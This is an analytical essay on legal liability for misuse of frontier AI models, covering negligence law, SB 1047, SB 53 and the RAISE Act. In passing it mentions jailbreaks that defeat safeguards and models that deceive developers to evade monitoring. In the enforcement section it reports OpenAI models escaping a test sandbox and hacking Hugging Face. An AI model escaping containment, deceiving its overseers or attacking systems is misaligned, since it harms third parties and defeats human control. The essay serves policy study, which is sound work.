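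Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the argument with an electric motor instead of a knife. In a letter published by The Batch (2024) on 5 June, he pointed out that the same motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Unlike the knife example, this one involves a second company, which builds the motor into a finished product.

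The engine comparison is about accidents instead of crimes. In a July 2024 interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper told Senator Wiener that some people thought his bill would be like making engine makers liable for car accidents. "And they are," Wiener replied, if the engine's design contributed to the crash and the maker was negligent. His reply is a good answer to the claim that component makers are never liable, but it doesn't quite answer the knife argument, in which the product works perfectly and the user is a criminal.

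Comparing AI models to hammers adds little to the knife comparison, except that fewer people think of a hammer as a weapon. Machine tools, such as laser cutters and computer-controlled mills, are more like AI models because they carry out instructions with a precision the user lacks. But the user has to give them a design, and an AI model can produce the design as well.

### Technology and applications

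Ng used the example of a motor to argue more broadly that regulators should regulate applications rather than technology. He defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs. Ng argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that nobody can tell whether a product built on a model is safe by examining the model.

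By 2021, Yann LeCun, then a leading AI executive at Facebook, already favoured regulating particular applications over technology in general, according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). The California Chamber of Commerce made the same argument against SB 1047 in April 2024, two months before Ng's letter (CalChamber, 2024).

Tort law gives the motor comparison some support. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have hesitated to impose strict liability on the maker of a sound component when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product, partly because the component maker could not insure against everything others might do with it. The concern is arguably stronger for AI models, which have far more possible uses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable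 to a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis, but the original developer probably should not be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

The distinction is less useful for the crimes that frontier AI laws address. A company that builds guided bombs has premises, employees and a licence it could lose. In scenario A, where a user makes a chemical weapon with the model's help, there is no company between the developer and the criminal. The only application is the weapon, which is already illegal. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, considered existing bans on such weapons and large cyberattacks sufficient, and argued that lawmakers should penalise bad conduct instead of targeting technology. But the penalty may not deter an attacker who expects to die or escape, and a prison sentence does not compensate victims.

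Many developers also sell finished products. A chatbot that a company designs for the public and runs on its own computers seems to meet Ng's definition of an application.

Ng credited the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications, not models. A reader of their blog, AI Snake Oil, objected that governments regulate the safety of planes and drugs even though people have misused both. The objection shows that the possibility of misuse is no reason to leave a product's design unregulated, but it is only a partial answer because, as the reader acknowledged, much plane and drug regulation concerns ordinary rather than malicious use.

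### Whether the maker was careless

The knife maker's best defence is that it took every sensible precaution. A blunt knife would be safer but useless, so a negligence claim would fail for lack of a breach.

Developers can say the same about much of what their models do. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can send malware to many more people. Making the developer pay just for releasing the model seems wrong in both cases.

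However, this defence depends on how the maker behaved, because a supplier can be careless with an ordinary tool. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a man who is shouting that he will kill his brother. Most people would blame the shopkeeper as well as the killer, though there is nothing wrong with the knife. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about AI, noting that negligence law can cover harm from carelessly entrusting someone with a highly dangerous model, even if the model has no defect.

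A developer that compares itself with a careful knife maker therefore assumes the point in dispute. In both scenarios, the developer promised a particular safeguard and then skipped it, which has no equivalent in ordinary knife making.

### What the criminal's choice changes

A knife maker is not liable for a stabbing, and the safer explanation is that it was not careless. The attacker's choice to commit a crime is a weaker explanation, because a foreseeable crime often does not excuse an earlier careless party, and anyone can foresee that some buyers will use knives to stab people. If the maker had been careless in a way that made stabbings more likely, the attacker's choice might not protect it.

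The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan quotes, explains why judges sometimes rule that shops selling cars or guns owed no duty. It may be "somewhat foreseeable" that a few customers will misuse the products, but society has traditionally accepted these sales, so the Restatement recommends that judges consider the public consequences before letting juries hear such claims. It recommends the same for claims about roadside displays that distract drivers.

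An AI developer could ask for similar treatment, but it would have to show that releasing the model was ordinary and acceptable. That is easy for a model that drafts emails but much harder for one of the first models able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

Tort law has no general exemption for tool makers. Congress passed a statute to protect gun makers from many suits over crimes committed with their guns, which it would hardly have needed to do if tool makers were already immune.

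### Control over the user

Many critics of SB 1047 thought developers were in the same position as a knife maker, who loses control of a knife after selling it. Pirate Wires (2024) objected to holding developers liable for crimes by third parties "beyond the developers' direct control".

The kitchen-knife comparison fits a hosted model poorly because the model runs on the developer's computers and answers each request as it arrives. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts. Ramakrishnan gives two recent examples. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, and OpenAI gives users who verify their identity wider access for risky cybersecurity work. Some ordinary tools can also refuse a request. Certain scanners and image-editing programs check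 for banknotes, for example, though people can find software without the check.

A model can also give far more help than a knife. *Thoughts on generative AI and responsibility* describes generative AI as a leap that reduces the skill and resources needed for a task, whether removing an object from a photograph or creating fake pornography for revenge. Unlike a knife, a model can adapt its help to the user, working out through questions what went wrong with their last attempt and suggesting a correction. This makes its contribution to a crime larger and gives the developer more chances to notice the misuse.

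Ng replied that safeguards do not work reliably. He pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, including a technique that Anthropic's own researchers had published. He argued that nobody can make a model that criminals cannot adapt, just as nobody can build a motor that cannot cause harm. Ng was right about this, but negligence law requires reasonable care, not a guarantee. A security guard who leaves the door open is careless even though a burglar can defeat most locks. Ng had some reason to worry about the bill's wording, though, because at the time it required "reasonable assurance" rather than "reasonable care".

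Fei-Fei Li, another critic, wrote that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use of their models. Marcus quoted the passage and disputed her account of how the bill worked. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* likewise said the bill demanded "superhuman foresight". But developers can take precautions against chemical weapons and attacks on power grids, which experts had been warning about for years, without predicting every crime. The bill also covered only models that cost more to train than most budding entrepreneurs could afford.

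### When the developer releases the weights

The knife comparison is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download. Like a knife maker, the developer must take precautions before releasing its product, and Ramakrishnan notes that the developer cannot fix flaws it discovers later.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, quoted in Reason, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for downstream misuse. That would be a loss, because outside researchers need access to the weights for some safety research, and people who defend computer systems can use open models too. Ramakrishnan thinks releasing a model with powerful hacking abilities may often be desirable if it helps defenders more than attackers.

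But the developer still decides whether to release the weights, and it can test the model for dangerous abilities first. If the tests show that the model gives novices usable instructions for a chemical weapon, the developer can keep it on its own servers. A knife maker rarely faces such a choice, because there is no safer way to supply a kitchen knife.

Criminals sometimes steal a model's weights. Ramakrishnan counts poor protection against theft among the ways developers create risks of misuse. Leaving weights poorly protected looks less like selling a knife than like leaving the key in a taxi, as the Connecticut driver did.

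### Whether liability would destroy a useful product

Ng's warning about tiny motors is convincing against the rule he described, which makes the manufacturer pay whenever anyone uses a motor to do harm. That rule would be strict liability for all misuse. Wiener told Piper that he had considered strict liability and rejected it.

Suppose a new feature earns a developer $2 million and brings everybody else $8 million in benefits, but criminals use it to do $3 million of harm that no sensible precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million by offering the feature and would therefore withdraw it, even though society as a whole would be $7 million better off with it. Under negligence, a careful developer would not have to pay for the harm and would keep the feature, but the victims would bear the loss unless they could recover it from the criminals.

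Weil, who favours strict liability for frontier developers, argues that it would not suppress worthwhile products. If a model creates more value than it costs society, building it should be profitable even when the developer pays for the harm. But developers often receive only part of the value they create, as the example above shows. To address this, Weil proposes subsidising AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular request. A company that has to pay for every overdose will still want its model to avoid questions about safe doses of a common medicine, however much public money it receives.

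Negligence law reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, so even a careful developer may disable a useful feature to avoid being sued. Howard worried that only big companies with well-funded legal teams could create general-purpose tools under such rules. The concern is reasonable, but it supports clear limits on liability rather than complete immunity.

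### Wiener's answer about existing law

Wiener's main reply was that tort law already made developers liable, and more broadly than his bill would. His letter of 1 July to two of the bill's opponents, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), pointed out that anyone harmed could already sue the developer of any model, large or small. SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models and allowed only the attorney general to sue.

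Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that existing liability was limited, because contracts usually govern the use of software and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss that a contract covers. These limits apply to many disputes between a software company and its customers, but the victims of a chemical attack have no contract with the developer, and their losses are not purely financial.

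The firm had a stronger case that the bill added to developers' legal burdens, because ordinary tort law does not require annual audits or base penalties on the cost of training. Wiener's letter also said that the state could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but that same month Anthropic was complaining about large penalties for inadequate safety plans before any harm. The bill was narrower, as Wiener claimed, in who could sue and over which models, but not in what developers would have had to do before anyone was hurt.

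It is also uncertain how much existing law would help a victim. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful* concludes that it "will not be so easy" to impose liability on the creators of general-purpose models. This matters more now than it did in 2024 because by October 2026 the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Several senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability for misuse on makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

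### How much harm one user can do

A person with a kitchen knife can kill several people, but would find it very hard to injure 120 or do $2 billion of damage. Courts have changed the rules for manufacturers before as the scale of harm grew. Lawfare describes how twentieth-century courts decided that rules made for goods sold one at a time were inadequate for mass production, and developed strict products liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable even if it took all reasonable care. A knife maker may therefore have to pay if a badly made handle snaps and injures the cook, but a stabbing with a sound knife is different because the knife has no defect.

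The scale of the harm affects how much care is reasonable, though it does not prove that a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can find flaws in simple code with one that can attack critical infrastructure largely by itself. The second poses a much higher risk of serious harm, so releasing it requires more caution and a stronger justification.

Very large harms also make it harder to decide who should pay. Weil points out that full compensation for a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil therefore suggests requiring developers of dangerous models to buy insurance, so that at least some money is available. Ramakrishnan is less confident that insurers could cover so wide a range of misuse.

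johnswentworth would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the comments on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, one reader objected that this will more often be the victim than the manufacturer. The objection has some force in scenario B, where the utility could perhaps have secured its network better. It has almost none in scenario A, because people in a public place can do very little to protect themselves from a chemical attack.

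### Judging precautions in hindsight

In a later letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng raised the problem that a developer might take precautions that seem reasonable today, only for a jury to decide years later, after a disaster, that they were not. Knife makers seldom face this problem because everyone knows how to make an ordinary knife, while researchers disagree about how to make a model safe.

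Brookings answered complaints that "reasonable care" is vague by noting that the standard has hundreds of years of legal precedent. Under those precedents, a jury should judge the precautions by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. But the precedents don't specify which tests a developer should run on a new model, and jurors who have just heard about 120 injured people may find it hard to disregard the outcome.

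Judges can limit the danger by dismissing weak claims early, ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Ramakrishnan thinks they may need to do so often in misuse cases. SB 1047 would also have helped by directing courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of similar companies. Hindsight is also less of a problem when the developer itself chose the precaution, because a jury doesn't need to know much about AI safety to see that a company promised a safeguard and did not use it.

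### How far the comparison goes

The knife argument is strongest when a careful developer's model gives a criminal ordinary help. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, and asked whether AI was inherently more dangerous than a Google search. If a model gives an attacker only the information a search engine would have given him, and the developer has taken sensible precautions, it is hard to see why the developer should be liable when the search company would not be.

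Some in the industry argue that developers should have no liability for misuse of their models. Ramakrishnan cites a June 2024 post by Ng as an example of this view and calls it "indefensible", but does not conclude that every victim should win, accepting that courts may need to limit the duty of care.

In scenario A, a developer could fairly compare itself with a knife maker if it had tested its model and kept its safeguards running, and a determined user still got around them. The developer that skipped its promised safeguard cannot fairly make that comparison, and although it may still win on causation or duty, it would need evidence and legal argument about its own conduct.

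## California's SB 53: risk a developer will "materially contribute" to

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a working group of experts to recommend a different approach. One of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rewriting SB 53, which he had introduced that January, to follow the group's advice. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

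SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which it calls large frontier developers. They must assess "catastrophic risk", publish a plan for managing it, follow the plan and report certain incidents. The law doesn't require them to take reasonable care or forbid them to release a dangerous model. Because the duties center on catastrophic risk, the definition of that term largely determines which kinds of third-party misuse a developer must plan for.

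### The definition, phrase by phrase

The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute to" one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

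- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

In a negligence suit, foreseeability helps decide who pays damages, but in SB 53 it limits the risks a developer has to plan for. A developer could hardly call a chemical attack unforeseeable. Whether a risk is "material" is harder to judge because the law doesn't specify how likely a disaster has to be to count. Most people would worry about a one-in-10,000 chance of a nerve-agent attack, but a developer might call it immaterial.

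The four activities cover different routes to misuse. Deployment means letting outsiders use, copy or modify a model or build it into their own software, and includes publishing its weights. Storage matters if thieves copy the weights from the developer's servers. A developer can carry out all four activities carefully and still pose a catastrophic risk that it has to plan for.

The phrase "single incident" leaves out some very profitable crimes. Suppose a gang uses AI agents to extort $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The total is $2 billion, but the attorney general would struggle to describe the separate extortions as one incident. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

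There are also three exclusions. The first is lawful activity of the federal government. The second is harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The third is information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size).

SB 53's public-information exclusion, unlike SB 1047's, is not limited to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so a developer may be able to rely on an obscure journal that few people would know to look for. But the published information must be in a form similar to the model's output. If a model combines ten papers into one working procedure, none of the papers resembles what the user received. The source also cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on the fact that a rival's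 chatbot would have given the same answer. A website that had copied the chatbot's answer might qualify, because the website is not itself a foundation model.

### From SB 1047 to the final text

SB 1047 covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", while SB 53 covers risks to which the developer will "materially contribute". SB 53 also keeps "materially contribute" in the exclusion for other software, where SB 1047 had used it. The exclusion therefore adds little, because if a model did not materially contribute to a harm, deploying the model can hardly have done so.

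"Contribute" is probably an easier test to meet than "enable", because "enable" suggests that the attacker needed the model, while several people and things can contribute to the same attack. Anthropic's July 2024 proposal used similar words as a test of liability, but in SB 53 the phrase helps define a risk and doesn't make anyone liable for the result.

The bill changed considerably over the summer of 2025. The July wording below comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

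| | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | more than 100 | more than 50 |
| Event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | model can "conduct or assist in" one | model carries one out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Other crimes | "limited human intervention"; includes any serious or violent felony | same oversight test as cyberattacks; only murder, assault, extortion and theft |
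| Public information | no exclusion | excluded |
| Theft of model weights | reportable without any injury | reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | left blank | $1 million per violation |

The committee lowered the casualty threshold to 50, which widened the bill. It also proposed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created serious danger, and outside audits from 2030, but neither provision stayed in the bill. In September, the committee's second analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the cuts and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

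The most important change for third-party misuse was the removal of the words "or assist in". Under the July wording, a model that helped a human hacker had a dangerous capability. Under the final wording, a model poses a catastrophic risk only if it can attack more or less by itself, evade control or help with a weapon. The September analysis still gives models that write malicious code as an example of the danger, although a person who uses that code in an attack provides the human oversight that the enacted definition rules out.

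### What "materially contribute" might mean

The law doesn't define the phrase, and no court appears to have interpreted it yet. Three other areas of law use similar language.

Ordinary negligence law offers the closest comparison. California's standard jury instruction on causation, CACI No. 430, resembles Connecticut's. It defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which would help a developer whose user was skilled enough to succeed without the model. On this approach, a model would not contribute materially by saving a poisoner a few hours of library research, but it would by solving the problem on which the poisoner was stuck.

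Copyright law is a much worse guide. For decades, courts held people liable for infringement by others if they knew about it and "materially contributed" to it. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music was liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. If SB 53 required intent, its definition would cover almost nothing, because no large developer intends its model to help with nerve agents. The copyright cases concern who must pay for a wrong already done, so there is little reason to apply their limits to a duty to assess risks.

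The third comparison is with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A website loses that protection if it helps to develop the unlawful content. In a 2008 case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that this means contributing materially to what makes the content unlawful. Providing a neutral tool is not enough. A developer might like this test because, as in the kitchen-knife argument, it could say that its model answers everybody's chemistry questions in the same way. But SB 53 expressly lists "expert-level assistance" with weapons, which a model can give without being designed for crime.

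The committee's analyses also support a reading close to the negligence one. They quote the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from technologies such as search engines. The committee reasoned that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. "Materially" therefore probably requires help that makes a real difference compared with older tools.

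SB 53 requires a large developer to set its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The July analysis quotes two that companies were already using. OpenAI's covered models able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and Google's covered models that could cut the cost or resources needed for a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google's threshold is more precise than OpenAI's, and it is broader than SB 53 in one respect because it covers assistance to human attackers.

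### What developers have to do about misuse

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles ten subjects. Those that bear directly on misuse by other people include safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, along with the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

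These rules do not set a standard for safeguards, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promises to block requests for help with nerve agents, the attorney general can penalise it for not doing so. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", which is a fair description of what goes into a framework but understates the developer's duty to follow it.

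The arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can enforce very little against a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards." A company that has made a specific promise can also withdraw it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 comes closest to a general duty of care in the legislature's findings, which state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The Office of Emergency Services repeats this on its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the finding is a statement of intent, and the penalty section doesn't mention it. A developer that has a weak framework, describes it honestly and follows it appears to comply with SB 53.

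The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. For example, a developer could not lawfully claim that its model was unable to help poisoners if its own tests showed that it could.

Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce also wanted the law to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such exemption, and its definition of deployment expressly includes making a model available for modification. So a developer that plans to publish its weights should consider what people will do with the model after removing the safeguards.

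### Which incidents must be reported

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, if somebody dies or is injured as a result;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
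- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The rule on weights is unusual because one injury is enough to require a report, but the report comes late. If a gang steals the weights in March and uses the model to help poison someone in September, the developer has nothing to report until September, and the police lose six months. The July text would have required a report in March.

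When a developer publishes a model's weights, whether a modification is "unauthorised" may depend on the licence. If the licence lets anyone alter the model, a criminal who removes its safeguards has arguably acted with permission, and a resulting death would not fall under this rule. A stricter licence might make the same alteration unauthorised, so a developer that tried harder to restrict misuse could have more to report.

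SB 53 applies "materially contribute" to something that has already happened only in the second kind of incident. After an attack, the developer has to decide whether its model materially contributed, and usually only the developer has records of what the model told the user. If it concludes that the help was trivial, it won't report the incident. The attorney general can challenge that decision but has to find out about the incident first. Members of the public may also send in reports, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them.

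Smaller attacks are also hard to classify. Suppose a user releases a toxic gas that could have killed hundreds but injures only 30. The injuries resulted from a catastrophic risk, but the catastrophe did not happen. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as applying to incident reports. On that reading, the developer need not report the 30 injuries unless another category applies. They argue that if developers had to report only disasters, the government would learn little that it didn't already know.

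The deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and the developer must then report it to the police or another suitable authority. The committee's September analysis gives the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. A warning would be most useful at that point, but the example is hard to fit into the enacted text. Three of the four categories of incident don't apply until someone is hurt, and the fourth concerns models that deceive their developers. SB 53 apparently would not require the developer to report the discovery, though a sensible company would call the police anyway.

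Employees have somewhat more freedom, because a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency and reporting rules. Tech Policy Press objects that a whistleblower would have to show a material contribution to more than 50 casualties, which it calls "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous". The thresholds do apply, but the employee doesn't have to prove that they are met.

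### Penalties without proof of harm

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

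The penalties are smaller than SB 1047's largest, but the state doesn't have to show harm or an imminent threat. A developer breaks the law as soon as it skips a promised safeguard, whether or not a criminal later uses the model. The superseding-cause defence doesn't help the developer, because the state isn't holding it responsible for the crime.

### The scenarios under SB 53

Scenario A falls within the definition because a model gives a user expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and the attack seriously injures 120 people, more than twice the threshold. To invoke the public-information exclusion, the developer would need to find substantially similar help in a source other than a foundation model. It could also argue that its contribution was not material, but that would be difficult if the user had no training in chemistry before using the model.

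The developer must report the attack within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if, for example, the user is still at large with more of the weapon. Skipping the safeguard is itself a violation. If the developer had also told the public that the safeguard was running, and then failed to report the attack, the attorney general could probably treat these as three violations and seek up to $3 million, or $25,000 for each injured person. The injured people would receive none of that money and would have to bring their own negligence claims, which SB 53 leaves in place.

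Scenario B probably falls outside the definition, even though the attack causes $2 billion in damage. The criminal directs the model at every step, so a human supervises it throughout. The category for models that evade control does not cover the attack either, because the model followed its user's instructions. The attorney general might argue that the user tricked the model into escaping its developer's control, but then the user, more than the model, evaded that control. If no category applies, the attack is not a critical safety incident and the developer does not have to report it.

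The developer might still have to pay a penalty for skipping the safeguard, because liability under the penalty section depends only on whether it complied with its framework, and a framework may promise more than the law requires. Google's threshold, for instance, covered models that assist human hackers. The developer would argue that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and that a measure against human-directed hacking falls outside that definition. That argument is weaker if the same safeguard was also meant to stop the model from attacking on its own.

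### Agents that need little supervision

Scenario B is simple because the criminal watches every step, but many agents now need much less attention. A criminal might choose a target, tell an agent to break in and leave it running overnight. An instruction at the start is hardly oversight or supervision of what the agent does next, so this attack probably falls within the definition. The case is less clear if the criminal reads a summary in the morning and chooses which of three servers to attack next. Whether a billion-dollar attack has to be reported could then depend on whether that intervention was "meaningful".

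The speed of these systems makes real supervision difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No criminal directed that attack, but a criminal who spent ten seconds checking each action in an attack of that size would need about 47 hours. In practice, the criminal would glance at only a few actions, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as meaningful supervision.

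The attorney general could also argue that "oversight" means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm, so a criminal's supervision of an attack wouldn't count. The argument has some appeal, since a criminal's close attention makes an attack more dangerous. But the text refers simply to "human" oversight, intervention or supervision, and legislators deleted the wording that had covered models that assist with cyberattacks. A court would probably conclude that they meant to leave out human-directed attacks.

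The gap affects reporting more than planning. If a model can carry out a major cyberattack alone, its developer must assess that risk even if most criminals would supervise it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. Safeguards that stop such a model from attacking alone will usually hinder supervised attacks too. After an attack, though, reporting depends on what happened in that case, so a closely supervised attack may go unreported. The gap also remains for models that can help hackers a great deal but cannot carry out an attack alone.

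### The first year of enforcement

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As of 26 January, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above the law's computing threshold, and only OpenAI was also known to meet its revenue threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

The first prominent allegation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model that had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. If the group was right, OpenAI broke SB 53 even though no one was hurt. The dispute also illustrates a weakness that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had identified. The law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement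 relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. Because nobody was injured and the damage was limited, only the category for deceptive models could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI, but it was less clear that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

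The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The July 2025 text would have made a report more likely, because it covered loss of control that damaged property, and it covered deception even if the deception did not demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe.

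OpenAI's models carried out the breach without a criminal user, so it was not third-party misuse. If a criminal had directed the same attack, OpenAI would have had even less reason to report it, because the models would not have been deceiving the company. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious security breaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. These changes would address the Hugging Face incident but not a criminal's use of a released model.

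Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

There are also no official figures on incidents yet. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing annual summaries in 2027, but they will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out for the news site CalMatters. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The present definition may give the government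 almost no information about human-directed cyberattacks.

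## New York's RAISE Act: a test for intervening human actors, signed and then replaced

While California was still rewriting SB 53, New York's legislature passed a bill much closer to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing models that were too dangerous. It also included a test, which SB 1047 lacked, for deciding when harm done by a criminal counted as the result of the developer's activities.

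Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's text. The replacement has no such test. The original is still worth studying because no other frontier AI law has dealt so directly with criminals who intervene.

### The three conditions

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The harm also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with "no meaningful human intervention".

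The definition ended with a sentence about harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor". Such harm did not count as the result of the developer's activities unless all of the following were true:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

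### A substantial factor

The substantial-factor condition mostly restated ordinary negligence law. The jury in Connecticut's stolen-taxi case received almost the same instruction, as do juries in California. The condition added little to "materially enabled", because a model that materially enabled an attack would nearly always be a substantial factor in it.

In one respect, though, the condition was easier for the state to meet than the negligence rule. A person suing for negligence must connect the harm to something the developer did carelessly, such as skipping a safeguard. Under RAISE, the relevant "activities" seem to have been using, storing or releasing the model, whether carefully or not. The state could have met this condition just by showing that the attacker relied heavily on a model the developer had released. The developer's carelessness would have come up later, when the court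 considered whether anything could have prevented the attack.

### A "probable" consequence

"Probable" was the most important word in the test. In an ordinary New York negligence case, the crime generally need only be a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant created. California's model jury instruction is a little closer to RAISE because it refers to what someone would probably do.

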